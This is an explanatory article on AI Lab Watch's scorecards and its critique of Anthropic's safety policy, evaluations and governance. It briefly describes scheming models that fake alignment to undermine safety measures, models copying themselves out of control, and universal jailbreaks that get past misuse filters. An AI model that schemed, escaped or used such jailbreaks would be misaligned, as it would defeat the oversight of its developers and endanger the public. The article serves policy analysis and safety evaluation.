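# AI Lab Watch's assessment of Anthropic's safety practices and governance

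## How did AI Lab Watch score AI companies, and where did Anthropic rank?

AI Lab Watch was a website and blog where Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher in AI governance, scored the leading AI companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks from AI. He launched it in April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. Anthropic came first in the scores he published in July 2025, with 27 out of 100. He also criticised the company at length on the blog.

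Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it became the first company devoted solely to AI to go public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The original version matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) as an independent body of five people who have no financial interest in the company, choose part of its board, and will eventually choose a majority.

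### A scorecard run by one person

Stein-Perlman had done similar work before. In October 2023, the British government published 42 recommended practices for companies developing frontier AI, the most capable models at the time, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, compared the policies with the recommendations and found that the companies fell short. AI Lab Watch took much the same approach, listing what a careful company would do and then searching the public record for signs that each company did it.

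In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Stein-Perlman announced the site on 30 April and called it "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". He was looking for an institution to house it. His original plan had depended on public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded he would not get it, and he published mainly to collect feedback and decide whether to continue. When a reader wanted a simpler version for a mass audience, he replied that it would also need criteria that more people could agree on, less focus on existential risk, and a credible organisation and recognised experts behind the scores. He expected someone else to build one soon.

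He continued for another sixteen months. Reletter's newsletter directory page *AI Lab Watch* lists 20 issues, the last from September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's rating of AI companies, dates the site's latest update to 15 September 2025.

### The 2024 scorecard and its critics

The first scorecard had categories for deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research (work on making models do what people intend). Stein-Perlman listed criteria in each category and gave companies points for the ones they met. One criterion was whether a company let outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities. A reader proposed crediting Google DeepMind for giving the British government's AI institute early access to a model. Stein-Perlman replied that the credit should be small because the institute had received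 only a version with its safety training and filters in place.

Another reader thought OpenAI deserved credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the pledge covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Because the industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially, that amount might be quite small by 2027.

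OpenAI and Anthropic came out as the least bad companies, as one reader summed up the 2024 scores. Microsoft had 1% for risk assessment.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote the longest criticism. He thought the rubric focused too much on rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, and too little on dangers such as biological weapons. If Stein-Perlman believed loss of control was the main extreme risk, Hendrycks wanted him to say so at the top of the site and not present it as a general safety tracker. As an example, Hendrycks pointed to the training category, where a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check) as for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Yet outsiders can assess red teaming, and the oversight work overlapped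 with what two other categories already rewarded.

The security and governance scores seemed the wrong way around to him. Large technology companies have spent years learning to protect valuable systems, and he saw no reason to think that startups like Anthropic and OpenAI had caught up. He also argued that older companies have more processes to stop a leader from acting alone. About half of the governance points seemed to go to whistleblower policies and the absence of non-disparagement agreements, with none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He was also unimpressed by Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, which commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit. He wrote that in practice it just makes the company harder to sue.

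Stein-Perlman thanked him, said he had some factual disagreements, and offered a fuller defence if readers wanted one. Another reader wrote that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman said he had the same impression but had found no objective criteria that would capture the difference from public information. He asked for suggestions, and the best anyone offered was a checklist of basics such as hardware login keys. His admission is a serious concession for a scorecard with a security category, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private.

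The deployment criteria favoured companies that kept their model weights private (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it). Hendrycks and a second commenter objected that releasing a weak model's weights may do more good than harm, and that a company with a sound process for deciding whether to release them should not lose points for doing so. Stein-Perlman agreed in principle and admitted that some of the wording on his site contradicted this principle, but he doubted that applying it would change any company's score.

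### The 2025 scorecard

On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced all this with a new version, which he described as "from scratch" in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, designed the pages. An archived copy of the AI Lab Watch homepage shows the scores as of 13 July 2025, two months before the final update.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
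| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
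| Planning | 6% | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Risk assessment, the most heavily weighted category, means finding out whether a model can do dangerous things, or how close it is to being able to. The methods are capability evaluations, which test the model itself, and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Scheming is when a model pretends to be aligned while working against safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare for it above all in internal deployment, where a company's own staff use a model. If a company could not reliably prevent scheming, he wanted it at least to be ready to catch some scheming models and to use suspect models safely.

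Under safety research, he gave credit for publishing work on extreme risks and for helping outside researchers through mentoring and deep access to models. Misuse prevention covers safeguards against catrastrophic use by customers who use a model through the company's API. The security standard is that companies should be preparing to protect their weights and code, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. Information sharing covers incidents, risks and capabilities. A company scores on planning if it has thought through what it would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard.

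Anthropic's total is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by its weight:

0.27×44 + 0.21×3 + 0.14×68 + 0.12×12 + 0.12×3 + 0.08×35 + 0.06×14
= 11.88 + 0.63 + 9.52 + 1.44 + 0.36 + 2.80 + 0.84 = 27.47

Risk assessment and safety research supplied more than three quarters of Anthropic's total of about 27.4 points. DeepMind's total, calculated the same way, was 21.0, about 6.4 points lower. Anthropic scored 4.1 points higher than DeepMind on risk assessment, 1.8 on information sharing, 1.7 on research and 1.0 on misuse. DeepMind scored a combined 2.0 points higher on scheming (8% to Anthropic's 3%), extreme security (5% to 3%) and planning (26% to 14%). These three categories all concern preparation for more powerful AI than existed in 2025. They accounted for 39 of the 100 available points, of which Anthropic earned fewer than two and DeepMind fewer than four.

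The scorecard still had some of the features Hendrycks had disliked. Scheming had nearly twice the weight of misuse, although Stein-Perlman now wrote on the homepage that he worried about an existential catastrophe from future AI, which is close to the open statement of perspective Hendrycks had asked for. DeepMind now scored two points higher than Anthropic on security, but both were near the bottom of the scale, and Microsoft scored zero despite its long experience of guarding other people's data. The category measured readiness for a future threat, so a company with good ordinary security could still score zero.

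AI Lab Watch dropped its internal governance category, and none of the seven new categories covers who controls a company. Stein-Perlman set out his doubts about the Trust in the AI Lab Watch blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

### What the percentages are worth

On the site's homepage, Stein-Perlman called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". When he announced the 2025 scorecard, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked, if so, "why are there so many of them on the website?" The presentation seemed to him to be much more about scores than information.

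Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He said a more cautious format would lose a lot of real information, and he knew of no good way to play the numbers down while keeping it. A commenter called habryka, who had worked on the design, argued that without the table visitors would face a huge amount of prose, and that they could use the scores to decide where to look, usually where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

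Anders Lindström thought it silly to put a percentage on guesswork. Other readers downvoted him, but when he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, nobody in the thread answered. Judging by the homepage, a percentage is roughly the share of the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, weighted by importance, for which he could find public evidence. On that reading, Anthropic's 27% is not the probability that the company is safe, and the score would change if he added actions to the list.

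The ranking of the companies is more robust than their exact scores. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 25.6, DeepMind 20.1 and OpenAI 15.4. DeepMind led three categories, which Stein-Perlman gave 39% of the total weight. Shifting weight to those three would put DeepMind first only if they made up about 73% of the total. These calculations test only the weights. The category scores were also judgment calls, and reweighting does not address objections to the choice of criteria.

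Several people at the 2024 launch also worried that readers would take a high rank as proof that a company was safe. One commenter stressed that the scorecard compared companies that were all racing to build very powerful AI, and did not assess whether doing so was responsible at all. A company could come first and still cause a catastrophe. Another doubted that a list of good practices was the right thing to look at, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI for their survival and so have worse incentives than a division of a large company with other sources of income, regardless of how they do on individual criteria. The 2025 scores support the first objection, since the top company missed nearly three quarters of the marks.

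### Other ratings

The Future of Life Institute's index is close to the project that Stein-Perlman had expected somebody to build, with an organisation behind it and a panel of experts giving the grades. In July 2025, the month of the table above, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and DeepMind with a C−. Stein-Perlman's scorecard placed DeepMind above OpenAI, mainly because of its scores in the safety research, planning and scheming categories.

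A year later, Anthropic still ranked first with a C+. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. On a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and DeepMind 2.01. Anthropic led in five areas, while OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, the category that had contributed most to Anthropic's score on AI Lab Watch. Anthropic got a D+ in existential safety, the area closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns. Its overall grade is higher because the index also covers matters that he left out or weighted lightly, such as present-day harms and whistleblower protection.

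Critics of the index have made some of the same complaints as Hendrycks did in 2024. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their weights.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the safety policies that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score was about two thirds of the 51% that a company would get by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The scores measure written commitments,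 and a company may do more or less than it writes. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the 34% may no longer be current.

Anthropic's three first places are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ratings share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety-policy indicators and much of the evidence for them from SaferAI, and it still uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, with newer work added. All three ratings also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. In the four AI Lab Watch categories where Anthropic beat DeepMind, it gained 8.5 points, and 7.5 of those came from risk assessment, safety research and information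 sharing, where publishing either earns credit directly or provides the evidence for it.

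## Did AI Lab Watch think Anthropic's safety promises bound it?

Stein-Perlman thought the promises in the RSP bound Anthropic only loosely. He discussed them most in October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. He liked parts of the new version and objected to others, and he took back two of his criticisms after readers argued with him. Sixteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

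### How the policy worked

Anthropic (2026) describes the original RSP as a set of if-then commitments: if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards. It grouped these safeguards, which protect against misuse by customers and theft of model weights, into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what safeguards models several generations away would need.

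Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models until the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic hoped this would push its staff to build safeguards faster and lead other companies to copy the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

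Version 2.0, from October 2024, had two main thresholds. The weapons threshold applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse and theft. The AI research threshold applied to any model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or that dramatically sped up AI progress, and it required only the ASL-3 safeguards against theft.

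Anthropic estimated that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. More computing power contributed 4.2-fold, better algorithms 2.8-fold and improvements made after training 3-fold. A speed-up that fit two years of such progress into one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, had some small doubts about this figure. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic would have to infer it from noisy benchmark results. By the time a company has seen 1,000-fold growth over the past year, its current rate will already be higher. Meeting the threshold also requires more than a doubling of research progress. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold, growth from everything else has to rise from the usual 8.4-fold to about 290-fold, which is 2.7 times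 the normal rate on a logarithmic scale.

### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman judged the rewrite by a test that Bowman (2024) described in *The Checklist* while leading a technical safety research group at Anthropic. If another AI developer adopted a copy of the RSP and put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, the developer should still behave safely if the policy is well written, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. Bowman called this the LeCun test, presumably after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for dismissing such worries. Bowman also warned that too much detail too early could commit a company to expensive busywork.

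Stein-Perlman thought version 2.0 failed the test. Anthropic now described what its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse should achieve, and would argue later that they had achieved it. He accepted this because the exact measures are hard to work out in advance, but it made the procedure for judging the argument very important. That procedure was little more than a decision by the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. A CEO who didn't care about the risk could approve a weak argument. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside auditing, but Anthropic staff said nobody could provide it yet.

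One commenter asked why the decision did not go to the board or the Trust, and guessed that Anthropic feared the Trust would know too little or move too slowly. The commenter also wanted the officer to serve a single three-year term that the company could not cut short.

Stein-Perlman was pleased that Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3, even though they were not binding. Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: vetting customers who need looser restrictions, filtering requests and answers in real time, running slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards, and responding quickly to newly found ways around the safeguards. Its security plans included requiring several people to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. He tentatively thought the plans looked good, and he thought any company unwilling to commit to specific measures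 should at least publish what it intends to do.

He found almost nothing in the policy about scheming or a model copying itself out of the company's control. In 2023 Anthropic had used the term "containment", which covered both escape by a model and theft by people, though he noted that this made little difference at ASL-3. The new version covered only security.

Anthropic had also widened its exception for reckless rivals. In 2023 it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection, putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American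 government to act.

Stein-Perlman called the idea behind this "fine" but disliked the wording. He wanted Anthropic to distinguish between staying behind reckless leaders and trying to beat them. He thought a responsible company trying to win the race might be right to create a lot of risk if that lowered the total, so it shouldn't be judged only by how much risk it created itself. He also wanted Anthropic to give a much stronger warning, for example by publishing the number of deaths per year it expected to cause and saying that only the greater danger of doing nothing could justify them.

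### The dispute over testing dates

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In a review of the policy's first year, it also admitted finishing its latest round of tests three days late.

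Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being, though he expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous. He objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic said it would routinely check whether six months had passed and, if so, carry out a full assessment. Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped with the new policy, found this contradictory, because Stein-Perlman seemed to be asking for a commitment he had just described. Stein-Perlman replied that if the routine checks came every two months, one could fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half, so the full assessment would start six weeks late.

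Stein-Perlman did not suspect Anthropic of planning to do this. The loose wording annoyed him mainly because it made it harder to say that Anthropic had clearly committed to something, which he needed to do when comparing companies. Another commenter thought the update was reasonable, since nobody can know beforehand how long a thorough assessment will take, but agreed that the text did not quite guarantee one every six months. Stein-Perlman was right about the wording, but it mattered little in practice.

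### The criticisms he withdrew

Stein-Perlman's most serious accusation turned out to be wrong. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. In its test report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic treated 50% on a set of five tasks as a "yellow line", or early warning. Stein-Perlman accused the company of presenting the real threshold as only a warning. He wrote that he would have called it a lie, except that the Anthropic staff he had spoken to didn't seem to understand the problem.

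Hubinger said the difference was only in terminology. A yellow line was the score above which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the real threshold, the "red line". Stein-Perlman did not accept this until another commenter went through the documents. The appendix offered the five tasks only as examples and placeholders. The real threshold was 50% on a whole class of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. "Mea culpa. Sorry. Thanks," Stein-Perlman wrote, and he later said he thought he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it in public.

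The commenter who settled the matter still thought the yellow line was poor. An early warning should go off well before the real threshold, and five tasks are too few to ensure that. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five and so missing the warning line. However, Anthropic made the warning easier to trigger by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

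Stein-Perlman also changed his mind about security. He had complained that Anthropic had dropped various specifics from its ASL-3 security standard and had never published a promised list of its measures, and he called the new text too vague to feel good about. A commenter pointed out that it was clearer than the old text about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to agree that looser commitments were better. He wrote that nobody knew which measures would matter most, so committing a company to particular ones would waste resources. He still held that strong commitments of the looser kind need outside auditing, so his objection under the LeCun test still applied.

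SaferAI was harsher. One of its staff argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions that amounted to "trust us", and that a policy ought to become more specific as a company gains experience. Stein-Perlman answered point by point:

| SaferAI's claim | Stein-Perlman's view |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker AI research threshold | Yes, Anthropic had set it much higher |
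| Weaker weapons threshold | Not really, with one possible exception |
| Weaker ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | Yes, though the changes did not feel huge |
| Weaker ASL-3 security | No, but both versions were quite vague |
| Vaguer overall | Yes, but the old version was not precise either |

The last answer matters most to whether the promises ever bound Anthropic. SaferAI believed that a strict policy had been weakened, but Stein-Perlman thought the original had been less strict than people remembered, and the confusion over the five tasks supports his view.

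### Integrity incidents

Stein-Perlman also listed cases in which companies had apparently misled people or broken their word. AI Lab Watch's *New page* announced this list of "integrity incidents", which had a section on Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which people promise not to criticise a company.

Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements came up in the summer of 2024, after a scandal over similar agreements at OpenAI. A LessWrong user, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in July that the company had never made anyone's vested shares depend on such an agreement, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United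 States. He said Anthropic had come to see these terms as conflicting with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed could now say so.

In a follow-up, McCandlish clarified that he was not denying that Anthropic had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. The main accusation therefore stood, although the accuser knew of nothing at Anthropic like OpenAI's threat to withhold shares. In the October rewrite of the RSP, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. Stein-Perlman welcomed the written policy but wished the company would stop using non-disparagement agreements altogether.

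When a reader was surprised at how short the integrity page's Google DeepMind section was, Stein-Perlman advised reading only a little into it. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people around him heard more about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also said more in public and made more commitments. He thought this was good, but it gave them more opportunities to break their word. He knew of no integrity incidents at xAI apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was trustworthy. He had meant to compare the companies' overall integrity but gave up because he had little confidence in his judgments. The number of entries is thus a poor measure of honesty. Counting them makes Anthropic look worse for saying more in public, while the scorecard gives it credit for disclosure.

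### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic had dropped another early promise by May 2025. A commenter on the 2024 rewrite thought the company had removed its requirement to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company might have abandoned its original ASL-4 commitment. An update to the article added that Anthropic's web page on the policy's history did not highlight the change, but that a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

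Version 3.0, from February 2026, went much further. GovAI found that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment but moved the more demanding safeguards, including security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but that was not strong evidence that the danger was high. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.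 It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people would be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but admitted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. GovAI agreed that the exception for reckless rivals had made all the old commitments conditional in principle, but faulted Anthropic for not correcting the impression that its promise to pause was binding.

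GovAI's first reaction was fairly negative, because it thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It grew more positive on a closer look. GovAI thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either honoured it and fallen behind, or used the exception and had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. GovAI preferred an open withdrawal to either. It also valued the regular Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals that Anthropic offered in exchange. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) likewise gave Anthropic credit for breaking its commitments officially now instead of silently later, but complained that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

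GovAI's main reservation about the replacements was that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows it doing both. One goal was to build an internal method for getting around its safeguards that would match or beat all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses in those safeguards. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

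Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company said it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a say in outside reviews, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It still separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

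*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed. Anthropic has also admitted that it recognised an acceleration only after it had happened, which was one of Stein-Perlman's worries about the threshold in 2024.

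At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, run ambitious security projects and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It recommends defences against theft at roughly SL4, a level meant to stop state attackers, but does not promise to reach that level by itself. Its leaders decide how much more it does. Stein-Perlman had earlier written that leaders' reluctance to make moderate sacrifices held back safety at Google DeepMind more than a lack of good plans did, and that he thought the same of Anthropic.

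Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month as the release pause, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in AI development but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

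## Did Anthropic show that its models were properly tested and secured?

A company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it has no dangerous abilities or that safeguards would stop people from using them. Anthropic relied on the first argument until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Stein-Perlman thought the company had never properly made the first argument. He rated its evidence on misuse filters above that of its rivals but doubted its claims about security.

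### Scores without explanations

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman complained in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published results from their capability evaluations but mostly did not explain why those results meant that a model was safe.

Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Opus 4, was below its threshold for bioweapons and did not need the stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman could not tell how it had decided this. Anthropic gave a "threshold" for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered most. He called two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic had also written that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored too high on Anthropic's version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, for the test to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude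 4 models, it said only that they were below the threshold and did not mention its earlier view.

Anthropic relied on a comparison with Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Opus 4 had shown much greater ability on weapons-related tests, while Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly. Stein-Perlman objected that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. The comparison is some evidence, since Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 itself crossed the threshold. But its strength depends on where the threshold lies, which Anthropic had not explained.

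Anthropic's reasoning on cyberattacks was also unclear. Its key tests were exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks. In one set of four, Opus 4 solved two, and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For another set of three, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two. Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous abilities. This question mattered less than the one about bioweapons, because the October 2024 RSP had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

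Other researchers had similar trouble interpreting the reports. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests were sets of closed questions that a computer can mark, compared with 50% at OpenAI and 80% at DeepMind. Outsiders can interpret scores on these tests because they can usually see sample questions. For other tests, the companies gave too little information to show what a score meant. Anthropic relied least on simple quizzes, but as a result outsiders could interpret a smaller share of its results than of the other companies'.

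### How hard the testers tried

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Stein-Perlman's main example was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. On part of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap of 0.30 between the two testers was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

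Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that the real reason was worse elicitation and wanted Anthropic to explain, though he allowed that it might have a good reason. He admitted that METR's way of reporting its results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. Some of the gap may therefore come from scoring, but outsiders could not tell how much. Still, a reader who saw only Anthropic's score of 0.21 would have had no reason to suspect that another team's score was more than twice as high.

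Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed one attempt at each AI research task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten tries because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman preferred several attempts because users can often try again or pick the best of several answers.

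Anthropic had admitted to weak elicitation before. It said in its report on Claude 3 Opus that it had probably brought out substantially less than the model could do, and in October 2024 it said that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. It still called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and Stein-Perlman wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he didn't believe this. Hubinger replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. Stein-Perlman had already agreed with that for the latest round of tests. This argument holds only while models are far from the thresholds, and by May 2025 Anthropic could not say that Opus 4 was.

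When a reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* asked "So what?", Stein-Perlman answered that he didn't know. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample. Anthropic had noticed that Sonnet 3.7 was improving at tasks related to biological weapons, and it decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model before it knew whether they were necessary.

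### Filters against misuse

By August 2025 four companies were saying that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. They now had to stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' services and from obtaining the weights, since anyone with the weights can easily disable the safeguards. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman compared the companies' claims.

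| Company | Published evidence on misuse filters | Claim about security | His view of the security claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan, decent evidence | Stops most attackers, including organised criminals | Adequate if true, but doubtful |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan, decent evidence, but less than Anthropic | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
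| DeepMind | Almost none | Meets SL2 | Believable, but too low |
| xAI | Mentions "filters" without details | Stops motivated attackers other than states | Very implausible |

Anthropic's real-time filters are language models. To train them, the company described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated examples of each, and taught the filters to tell them apart. Experts had advised Anthropic that an AI model would add to the danger mostly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections, and did not try to block every widely available fact. Testers, including outsiders whom Anthropic rewarded for attacking the filters, found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had found fixes.

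Stein-Perlman did not think this amounted to a full safety case, meaning a complete, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. He also wrote that some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on.

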